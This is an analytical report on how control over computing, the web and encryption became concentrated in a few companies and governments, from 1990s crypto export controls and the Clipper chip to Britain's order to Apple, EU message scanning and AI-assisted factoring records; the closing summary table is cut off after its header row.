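Companies gained control over software while most of the world's computing hardware remained in private homes and offices. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated how many instructions per second all general-purpose computers could carry out between 1986 and 2007. They multiplied the number of each kind of device in use by its typical speed, then added the results. The total grew by 58 percent a year, doubling about every 18 months.

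| Device | Share in 1986 | Share in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 33% | 66% |
| Game consoles | 9% | 25% |
| Phones and other handhelds | None | 6% |
| Servers and mainframes | 17% | 3% |
| Pocket calculators | 41% | Under 1% |

Supercomputers had well under 1 percent in 2007. The large share for calculators in 1986 is a reminder of how little computing there was.

These are shares of maximum installed capacity, not of work done, so a home computer that was switched off all day counted in full (López and Hilbert 2012, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity*). Servers are certainly busier than personal computers. If, to use invented percentages, personal computers did useful work at 2 percent of their capacity and servers at 30 percent, servers in 2007 would have done about two thirds as much computing as all personal computers together.

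Data centres have since taken a much larger share of computing power, mainly because of AI. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the AI chips sold so far had the combined power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard data-centre chip. Each H100 can do about 1,000 trillion simple calculations a second, so together they could do about 15 billion trillion. If the world has 1.5 billion personal computers averaging 3 trillion calculations a second and 5 billion phones averaging 1 trillion, those devices can do 9.5 billion trillion, and AI data centres have about 60 percent of the total. If the personal devices are twice as fast as that, the share is 44 percent. At the original speeds, the share is now above 80 percent if the stock of AI chips tripled during 2026, which is roughly the recent rate.

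This rough estimate is not directly comparable with the 3 percent for servers in 2007, because Hilbert and López put graphics chips, from which today's AI chips developed, in a separate category. Ordinary programs also gain little from AI chips, so a laptop is still as useful for writing or accounting as before.

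## The early web

Programmers in the 1990s depended on Windows to reach most computer users, but anyone with a web server could publish a page without a company's permission, and readers could open it on any operating system. The standards that made this possible are still open, although a few companies now handle most web traffic, search and social networking.

### How the web spread

The British programmer Tim Berners-Lee designed the web around 1990 at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva. It needed only a few conventions: a format for addresses, a protocol called HTTP for requesting pages, and a language called HTML for writing them. Any browser that followed these conventions could read pages from any server that did the same.

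In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to its web software and let anyone use it for free. Earlier that year the University of Minnesota had announced licence fees for some users of Gopher, a rival system for browsing documents that was then more popular. Many people who ran Gopher servers moved to the web. The fees may not be the only reason, because web pages could also include pictures. Matthew Gray, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted 130 websites in June 1993 and about 23,500 two years later.

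Publishing was cheap and unrestricted. An ordinary PC could act as a server, the software cost nothing, and many universities gave students space for their pages. In *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (2016), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler writes that early internet providers needed little more than modems and a phone line. Phone companies had to carry their calls, and more than 5,000 providers competed.

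Benkler argues that open protocols would not have been enough without this competition, computers that ran any program, and a culture that resisted authority. He gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two AOL employees put online in March 2000. AOL feared copyright claims and tried to withdraw the program a day later, but it was free software. Other people already had the code, and they built new file-sharing networks with it.

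Publishing on the early web was still limited to a fairly wealthy group who could learn HTML and pay for hosting, as the essay *The web was always about redistribution of power. Let's bring that back* points out. Most other people began publishing only when companies offered simple tools, and those companies then controlled what their users could publish.

### How new points of control offset the design

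Benkler mainly argues that the internet's basic protocol stayed open while companies gained control at other points, such as app stores and home broadband. Upgrading from copper phone wire to fibre means digging up streets, so few companies can afford to compete, and those that remain can slow the traffic that reaches a home or charge for it.

Cloud computing, which runs programs and stores files on a provider's machines, created another point of control. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had uploaded them did not hold the rights. A bookshop could not have done that with paper copies. Storing many people's data in one place also makes that data easier for governments to collect. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had collected millions of records from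 inside Google's and Yahoo's cloud systems.

The web's standards changed too. Netflix wanted browsers to stop viewers from copying its films, and Microsoft, Apple and Google pressed the web's standards body to include copy protection. Mozilla, the non-profit organization behind the Firefox browser, had opposed such technology for years. In 2014 it gave in because it expected to lose users who could not watch Netflix. Anyone could still write a browser, but a popular one risked losing users if it refused copy protection.

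However, Benkler also reports that the share of American adult internet users who had uploaded a video more than doubled between 2009 and 2013, to about a third. Many of them used YouTube, so more people published video while one company gained control over its distribution. He also does not treat decentralization as good in itself, since the same open design helped criminals and spammers.

### Concentration, one service at a time

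**Traffic.** Labovitz et al. (2010), in *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, measured the data passing between networks at 110 operators. In July 2007 the top 150 networks sent 30 percent of it. By July 2009 the top 150, out of roughly 30,000 networks on the internet, sent more than half. Google's share rose from about 1 percent to 5 percent, largely because it moved YouTube, which it had bought in 2006, onto its own network.

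Over the same two years, file-sharing between users' own computers fell from 40 percent of traffic to under 20 percent in five consumer networks that Labovitz and colleagues studied more closely. Streaming video and download sites probably replaced much of it.

AppLogic Networks' *The Internet Phenomena Report* (2025) attributes more than half of traffic to eight companies: Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Netflix, Disney and TikTok. AppLogic sells traffic-management products and used data from its own customers. It also counted companies rather than networks, and a company may own several networks, so its figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one. But the fall from 150 networks to eight companies is probably too large for the change in method to explain.

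**Hosting and content delivery.** Many sites now use a content delivery network, which keeps copies of their pages on servers near readers and filters out attacks. W3Techs (2025), a service that surveys web technology, found that 20.9 percent of all websites used Cloudflare, the largest such network, in December 2025. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) put the share at 23.9 percent by July 2026.

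Cloudflare has 84 percent of the market for this kind of service, which alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 7,000. But more than 70 percent of websites use no such service. Cloudflare's market share is lower among the top 1,000 sites, at about 60 percent.

Estimates of how concentrated web hosting is depend on the sample. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) found that in January 2026 Cloudflare accounted for 40 percent of the internet addresses behind a set of websites and Amazon for 17 percent. It counted a site once for each of its addresses, which favours large providers. In *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024), Akiwate, Habib and colleagues studied the 10,000 most popular sites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. One provider hosted 60 percent of the sites on Thailand's list, and no provider hosted more than 14 percent of those on Iran's.

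A country with low concentration can still depend on foreign providers. Akiwate and colleagues found that several former Soviet countries had fairly low scores but relied heavily on Russian providers. American sanctions and the Iranian government's own restrictions probably contributed to Iran's score. High concentration does more immediate harm when a provider fails. On November 18, 2025, a faulty file crashed part of Cloudflare's software, and many people could not reach sites including X and ChatGPT for about three hours.

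Google sent 89.5 percent of the visits that reached websites from search engines in 2025, and Microsoft's Bing sent 3.1 percent, according to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land. The data exclude searches that end on the results page and sites that do not use Cloudflare, so they probably understate Chinese search engines. In the late 1990s, AltaVista, Excite, Lycos, Yahoo and others shared the market, and Google was a newcomer.

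**Social networks.** On an average day in 2024, 90 percent of the households in AppLogic's sample connected to Facebook, 80 percent to WhatsApp and 63 percent to Instagram. Meta owns all three. These figures measure reach and reveal little about how people divide their time. In November 2025 a US judge rejected the government's claim that Meta held a monopoly, because he found it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Facebook had overtaken MySpace, which had looked unbeatable a few years earlier.

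**Email.** In AppLogic's data, Gmail reached 74 percent of households and 49 percent of mobile users each day in 2024. Gmail users can write to people on any other service, so Google can't keep them by cutting off their contacts. Its power comes more from setting conditions for everyone who writes to Gmail users. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to prove their identity, offer easy unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. These are sensible rules against junk mail, but Google didn't need a public body's approval to impose them.

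### How an early lead grows

Part of this concentration comes from cumulative advantage, a process in which sites gain new links in proportion to the links they already have. People link to pages they have seen, and they are more likely to have seen pages that many others link to.

Suppose two equally good sites start with one link each, and each site's chance of getting the next link equals its share of the existing links. The first new link is equally likely to go to either site, but the site that gets it then has a two in three chance of getting the next one. After ten new links there are twelve in all, and the chance that one site holds at least nine of them is 55 percent. If each new link were equally likely to go to either site, regardless of past links, that chance would be only 11 percent.

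The lead also becomes harder to reverse as links accumulate. If one site has 750 links out of 1,000 and the next ten all go to its rival, its share falls only from 75 to 74 percent. In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed that this process gives a few pages a huge number of links and most pages very few. In their model, a page that joined when the web was a hundredth of its present size has about ten times as many links as one that joined recently.

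The cumulative advantage model overstates the importance of a site's age. Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman replied in 2000 that older websites did not tend to have more links than younger ones. Google and Facebook beat older rivals, so a much better product can overcome a late start. Cumulative advantage better explains why so few sites dominate than which ones do. It also affects only distribution, since people can still publish whatever they like on a site with few links.

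### Why people stopped running servers

A person can still run a web server on a home computer, but few people do, partly because of the upkeep. When someone discovers a flaw in server software, criminals begin searching the internet for machines without the fix, sometimes within hours. The owner of one small site has to follow security announcements, install updates, keep backups and replace failed disks. A hosting company does the same work once for thousands of customers.

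Home connections make it harder to run a web server. Many send data much more slowly than they receive it, and home routers often block incoming requests by default. Anyone who also wants to run a mail server has to persuade the large email providers that its messages are not spam.

Attacks are harder for a single owner to handle. In a denial-of-service attack, many machines send so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. If a home line carries 100 megabits a second and an attacker sends 1,000, filtering at the server doesn't help because the line is already full. Someone with a larger connection has to discard the unwanted traffic before it reaches the home line. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare detected 519 percent more very large attacks than before, though it sells protection against them and so has a reason to emphasize the danger.

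The economics resemble those of Samuel Insull's power stations. Suppose 1,000 sites each face an occasional attack of 100 gigabits a second, but no more than five are attacked at once. The sites would need 100,000 gigabits a second of spare capacity if each protected itself, but only 500 if they shared a service. Sharing also gives the service the power to drop a customer, as Cloudflare did in 2017 when it stopped protecting the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer.

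Anyone could still legally run a server, but people gave up the work because someone else would do it better for a few dollars a month or for free.

### Why decentralized alternatives failed to win users

Many developers tried to give people back control of their data. Some designed personal data stores, which would hold a person's records and let companies see them only on agreed terms. Others built social networks that ran on many independent servers. By early 2012 Wikipedia listed about 40 such networks. One of them, Diaspora, had raised more than $200,000 from the public after privacy scandals at Facebook and Google.

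In *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures* (2012), Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues asked why hardly anyone used such systems. They suggested several causes and thought no single one was decisive.

| Kind of cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Technical | Search, spam detection and lists of popular topics are hard to produce without seeing everyone's data, and separate servers can be slow or unavailable |
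| Standards | Many developers must agree on each feature, while a single company can add one in days |
| Economic | Hosting, development, spam control and advertising cost less per user for a large service, and it may be nobody's business to run the smaller parts |
| Cognitive | Users must install software, make more decisions and manage their own security |
| Social norms | A post copied to other people's servers is harder to delete or keep out of search results |

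Even a simple feature like bold text caused trouble. If one network allowed it and another did not, their users would see garbled messages from each other. The only network that had real users and some ability to connect to others was identi.ca, which carried short public text posts. It limited posts to 140 characters so they would also fit on Twitter.

Narayanan and colleagues also doubted that hosting one's own data gives privacy. Someone who moves their data from Facebook to a rented Amazon server has more control, but Amazon will still hand the data over if a court orders it to. If the data is on a machine at home, the owner still has to trust the software and hardware. And once the owner shares a photograph with a friend, nothing technical stops the friend from passing it on.

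In their paper, they argued from a survey of designs and said that interviews with users and developers were still needed. Their advice has held up fairly well. They told developers to offer something besides privacy, make sure that somebody had a financial reason to run each part, and start with short public posts instead of copying all of Facebook. The decentralized networks that later attracted millions of people, Mastodon and Bluesky, both began with short public posts.

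### What stayed open

In 1995 Netscape and Microsoft were competing to control both browsers and web servers, and each added as many features to its products as it could. Apache, a free server program that volunteers began developing that year, stayed fairly simple and let anyone write extensions for it. Within a few years it was by far the most popular web server. The publisher Tim O'Reilly attributes its popularity to this design, and notes that other open-source projects without such a design never attracted many contributors.

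Being free must have helped Apache, since Netscape charged around $1,500 for its first basic server program. Apache also faced no network effect like the one that protected Windows. Any browser could read pages from any server, and visitors didn't know which program had sent them, so a site's owner could switch without losing visitors.

Apache did not keep the rest of the web open. As O'Reilly says, free server software let companies like Google and Amazon grow without depending on Microsoft. These companies then built services on it that nobody else could copy or run.

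Wikipedia attracted nearly all the readers of online encyclopedias without gaining the power over them that such a dominant site usually has. It started in 2001, and its licence lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it elsewhere. Some Spanish-speaking volunteers did this in 2002, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. It never has, and a non-profit foundation has run it on donations since 2003. A commercial owner could have offered the same licence, but would have had more to gain from changing it later.

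Wikipedia still depends on others to send it readers. In October 2025 its foundation reported that visits by people had fallen about 8 percent in a year, and blamed AI chatbots and search engines that answer questions themselves, often using Wikipedia's articles.

The protocols have stayed open for a different reason. A company that replaced HTTP with its own version would cut its customers off from every site that kept the old one, so the network effect protects the open standard. It also protects the feeds that carry podcasts. Large companies instead influence the standard by helping to develop it. The latest version of HTTP, for example, grew out of work at Google, which published it for everyone to use.

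### What standards can do

In RFC 9518, a 2023 document in the internet's main series of technical papers, Nottingham argues that open standards are necessary for decentralization but cannot guarantee it. Companies can ignore them. XMPP, a chat standard, lets users of different services exchange messages, but many of its largest operators turned that feature off. Google's chat service began connecting to others in 2006, but Hangouts, which replaced it in 2013, did not support such connections.

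Nottingham therefore advises engineers against rejecting every design that might lead to centralization. They can do more by making it easy to switch services, for instance with a common format for contact lists. A standard should also be complete enough to be useful without one company's additions, yet simple enough for several groups to implement. These two aims conflict, and browsers have become so complex that very few organizations can build one.

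Nottingham sees more promise in law, which can require companies to use a standard. The technical work still matters, because a legislature that orders services to connect needs a workable specification. These are his own views, not an agreed position of the internet's standards body, but the record of chat and social networks fits them.

### Portability and connection

Since May 2018, European law has given people a right to a portable copy of their personal data. Someone leaving Facebook can take their photographs and posts, which makes switching easier. But their friends stay behind, so the network effect is as strong as before.

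Rules that require services to connect with one another address that problem directly. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with rival services that request it. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Both were tiny, the feature was available only to users in Europe, and they had to turn it on. In 2025 Utah passed a law that requires social networks to let users move their data and connections to competitors, starting in July 2026. It is too early to know whether either rule will lead many people to switch services.

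Some social networks connect to one another without being legally ordered to. Mastodon, which started in 2016, runs on thousands of independent servers whose users can follow one another. Its monthly active users rose to about 2.5 million after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, then fell below a million. Bluesky, which lets people move their accounts and followers to another host, passed 40 million registered accounts in late 2025, but the company hosted nearly all of them. Meta's Threads, which had about 400 million monthly users in 2025, lets users share posts with Mastodon. If Threads disconnected, Mastodon users would lose the largest network they can reach, and most Threads users would hardly notice.

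### The Google search case

The US government sued Google in 2020 over the payments that made it the default search engine in browsers and phones. These payments totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that the contracts behind these payments covered about half of American searches.

Users can change the default in seconds, but many don't. Bing handled about 80 percent of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, compared with about 6 percent of all American searches. Edge users may like Microsoft more than most, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The contracts also gave Google more data on what people click, which search engines use to improve their results. Google received about nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined.

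Mehta's September 2025 remedy addressed both problems but did not break up the company. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini AI app. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and data on users' searches and clicks, and sell them search results. Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell Chrome. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal a few weeks later.

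Google may also keep paying to be the default, provided the deal is not exclusive. Mehta worried that banning the payments would hurt the companies that receive them. One of them is Mozilla, which gets most of its income from Google and uses it to develop Firefox, one of the few browsers that do not depend on Google's or Apple's code.

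## Encryption

Early web pages and emails crossed the internet in readable form, so whoever ran the networks in between could read or copy them. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can recover it. Until the 1970s, strong codes and the skill of breaking them belonged almost entirely to governments. Billions of people now use strong encryption every day, mostly without noticing, but nearly all of them get it from a few companies.

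### What public-key cryptography changed

In older systems, the sender and the recipient used the same key, so they had to share it secretly before they could write to each other. For 1,000 people to write privately to one another, each pair needed its own key, for a total of 499,500 keys. Armies and embassies could send keys by courier, but two strangers had no practical way to exchange one.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone may know and a private one that stays secret, so a thousand people would need only a thousand pairs. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invented a practical system of this kind, now called RSA. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the same ideas a few years earlier,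 but the agency kept them secret until 1997.

RSA works because multiplying two primes is easy but finding them from their product is hard. In a toy version, the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is their product, 33, together with the number 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who splits 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use products of 617 digits, which nobody is publicly known to have split.

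The owner of a private key can also use it to sign a document, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

### Washington tries to keep control

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the first code meant for ordinary business. IBM designed it with input from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its 56-bit key was shorter than those in IBM's earlier designs. A key of that length has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could try them all in a day.

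Critics also suspected, probably wrongly, that the NSA had planted a weakness in the tables central to the design of DES. When Eli Biham and Shamir published a powerful new attack around 1990, DES resisted it unusually well. One of its designers later confirmed that IBM had known about the attack in 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The short key was a real weakness, though. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

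American law classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email using public keys. Copies soon appeared on the internet and abroad. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's entire source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

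In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would scramble phone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. During each call, the chip would send a block of data containing the key to that call, locked with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could get both halves, unlock the block and decrypt the conversation.

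The chip was voluntary, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys Washington held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the block's only protection against forgery was a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try false blocks until the other phone accepted one, and then hold a conversation the police could not decrypt. Hardly anyone bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

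Export controls lasted longer. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys in the export version. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days on borrowed computers.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued over the controls in 1995 after the State Department told him he would need an arms dealer's licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules in January 2000. Companies could now export ordinary commercial encryption with keys of any length after a single review, and open-source developers only had to notify the government.

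### Why control failed

The government was trying to control software that anyone could copy. Inspectors can trace an unlicensed radio transmitter by its signal, but a copied program emits no signal, and the ideas behind it were in libraries. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries. The export rules could no longer keep encryption from foreigners, and they cost American firms sales.

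Business also needed strong encryption at home. Online shoppers send card numbers to sellers they have never met, so online trade depended on the kind of encryption that Diffie and Hellman had made possible. In the 1970s the main users had been governments and banks. By the late 1990s software companies, retailers and civil liberties groups were lobbying for the same change. The court rulings probably added pressure, but they came too late and were too uncertain to explain the outcome on their own.

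The controls still did some harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and web servers into using the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, because the software still supported them.

Winning the right to use encryption was not enough to get people to use it. In 1999 Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar asked 12 people to send signed and encrypted email with PGP. Only a third succeeded within 90 minutes, and some sent the secret message unencrypted by mistake. Users had to create keys, find other people's keys and judge whether those keys were genuine. Encryption reached the public once companies did this work for users.

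### Who supplies encryption now

Stanford CIS (2023) defines end-to-end encryption as a technology that makes a message unreadable to everyone except the sender and the intended recipient. Even the company that carries the message can't read it. With most encrypted web traffic, however, the website can read everything users send it. So can Cloudflare if it protects the site, because it normally decrypts the traffic.

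| What users rely on | Largest suppliers | Approximate position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encrypted messaging | WhatsApp | More than 3 billion monthly users |
| Phone operating systems | Google's Android, Apple's iOS | 72% and 28% of phones in use |
| Web browsers | Chrome, Safari | 70% and 15% of page views |
| Website certificates | Let's Encrypt | 60% of sites whose issuer is known |

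WhatsApp and other companies use a published encryption protocol that the non-profit messaging service Signal developed. Anyone can build an equally secure app, but people tend to choose WhatsApp because their contacts already use it. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can't read the messages but can see who writes to whom and when.

A browser that receives a public key from a bank's website has to know that the key belongs to the bank. A certificate is a signed statement from an issuer that it does. Let's Encrypt, a California non-profit, began issuing certificates free and automatically in 2015. The encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox rose from about 40 percent then to about 80 percent by 2020. Let's Encrypt's market share alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,600, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

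This concentration is less dangerous than it looks, because a website keeps its own private key. Its issuer can't decrypt the traffic, and the owner can move to another issuer in minutes. A bad issuer can still issue a certificate to an impostor. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a small Dutch issuer, created a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browsers accept certificates only from issuers on an approved list, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists. After Google announced in 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a well-known issuer, Entrust sold that part of its business to a competitor.

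### Britain's order to Apple

When millions of people encrypted messages with their own copies of PGP, a government had no single provider it could order to help. Now that companies such as Apple and Meta provide the encryption, it can order them. Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups and photos on the user's own devices, so Apple can't open them even under a court order. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the setting for British users that February (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

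Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. According to a later judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had dropped its demand for a "back door" to Americans' data. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the government had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026.

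On November 19, 2026, the three judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. They had found that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about it, according to Stanciuc's *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (2026). The notice's contents remain secret. The judges have not considered whether it is lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. In late November, people outside Britain could still turn the setting on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

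A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home or car and that "the online world is no different". According to the spokesperson, the notice only requires Apple to maintain the help it already gave. The comparison is fair for any one suspect, but the order to Apple removed a protection from every British user, whereas a warrant to search one house does not weaken the neighbours' locks. Hackers might also steal a key that Apple holds for British police, or another government might demand it. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into American phone companies and reportedly reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

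The order did not outlaw encryption. Apple's messages and video calls are still end-to-end encrypted in transit, and a British iPhone owner can still make an encrypted backup on a computer at home. But few people will take the trouble, and the rest may have copies of their messages in iCloud backups that Apple can open.

### The European Union and message scanning

The European dispute concerns images of child sexual abuse. Software turns each image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints from verified abuse images. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo now voluntarily scan some unencrypted messages. A company that carries end-to-end encrypted messages can't do this on its servers. It would have to check images on the user's phone before encrypting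 them, a method called client-side scanning.

The European Commission proposed in 2022 that authorities could order scanning, including on encrypted services. Member governments argued about this for three years, until Denmark secured a compromise among them in November 2025 that dropped both compulsory scanning and the scanning of encrypted messages (Euronews, 2025).

Voluntary scanning of messages needs an exemption from European privacy law, and the old exemption expired on April 3, 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council adopted a replacement, the *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which lasts until April 2028. It excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". France consented but complained in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026) that the exclusion was too broad.

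Negotiations on permanent rules were still open in early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out but disagreed about unencrypted ones. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users, with prior approval, and only for known images. On December 1, a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, removed the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. Reuter quotes a warning from the German Bar Association that the change could permit client-side scanning. The talks were due to finish on December 8, and if they fail, the temporary rules will continue.

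Child protection groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, have a strong case that matching known images works and reveals nothing about innocent ones. The foundation also notes that the technique is already in use. But a group of cryptographers argued in 2021 that scanning everyone's phone amounts to bulk interception, carried out on each device instead of on the network. The software would look for whatever was on its list, and users could not easily tell if someone added political leaflets. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the EU scanning plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed a letter against it.

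Because a few services carry most messages, a voluntary scanning rule could have nearly the same effect as a compulsory one. If Meta chose to scan messages on users' phones, billions of people would have scanning software without any government ordering it. Other states compel companies to help. India can require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message, and China's counter-terrorism law requires internet providers to support decryption.

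### Breaking codes

A code is safe to use only while nobody can break it. Intelligence agencies long had most of the world's code-breaking skill, and the attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret in 1974 took about 16 years to become public. Since then, universities have published much of the best work on code-breaking. Governments now choose encryption standards through open competitions in which outsiders try to break the candidates.

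AI has recently made code-breaking faster. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal, because the world was already moving to new codes and could test them harder before relying on them.

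On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users of an affected method can't fix them with an ordinary software update. The companies did not name the methods and are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

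On December 2, the NSA had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three US agencies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may both be right, because an attack that is too expensive to use on ordinary people today could still be serious for a government whose secrets must last for decades. An adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and also saw no immediate threat.

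The case for withholding the attacks is that billions of devices still use the older codes, and publishing an attack would help criminals before anyone could replace those codes. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newer US standards, called post-quantum because their designers meant them to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. But a hospital or a small software firm can't tell whether its own system is affected, so for now it has to trust the two companies and the governments they informed.

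Concentration among browser makers has helped speed the move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. By late 2025, more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled used post-quantum methods to agree on keys, largely because a few browser makers had updated their software. Old equipment and neglected servers will take much longer to update, and most website certificates still use the older methods.

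Two public records set in September suggest the opposite. From 2020 until then, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. On September 3, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). AI agents and graphics chips (GPUs) helped, according to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both factors, and anyone can check them by multiplying.

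The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once. Renting them at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $526,000, which a company or a criminal gang could afford but most individuals could not. AI agents have therefore spread the expertise faster than the computing power. A 1,024-bit number is around 30 times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number is tens of billions of times as hard, by the standard formula for the best public method. Most websites that use RSA have 2,048-bit keys. In November Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys, but larger keys remain secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

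### Which layers stayed spread

The public still knows how to make strong codes and has the tools to use them. Published algorithms and free software are on too many computers for any government to collect. Knowledge of how to break codes is shared less evenly, and two AI companies and some governments now know things about the internet's security that other defenders do not.

Encryption's infrastructure and distribution have become concentrated, but regulation did not cause this. The main causes were network effects in messaging, and convenience and free certificates in certificate issuance. Switching is hard only in messaging, because someone who leaves WhatsApp has to persuade friends to leave too, while a website owner can replace a certificate issuer without telling anyone.

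Legal permission is still mostly widespread in the United States and Europe, where anyone may write, publish and use strong encryption. That right protects people who run the software themselves much better than people who rely on a large company. For example, the British government's actions ended an encrypted backup service for every iPhone owner in the country, although individuals' legal right to use encryption did not change.

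## What the six cases share and where they differ

British iPhone owners lost an easy way to encrypt their backups but kept the legal right to encrypt. Most of the other cases also had different outcomes at different layers, so the table marks each layer separately. "Spread" means many people or firms have held the layer throughout. "Re-concentrated" means a few companies or the state took control and still have it. "Reversed" means control was narrow for a time and later widened, at least in part.

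| Case | Knowledge | Tool | Infrastructure | Distribution | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
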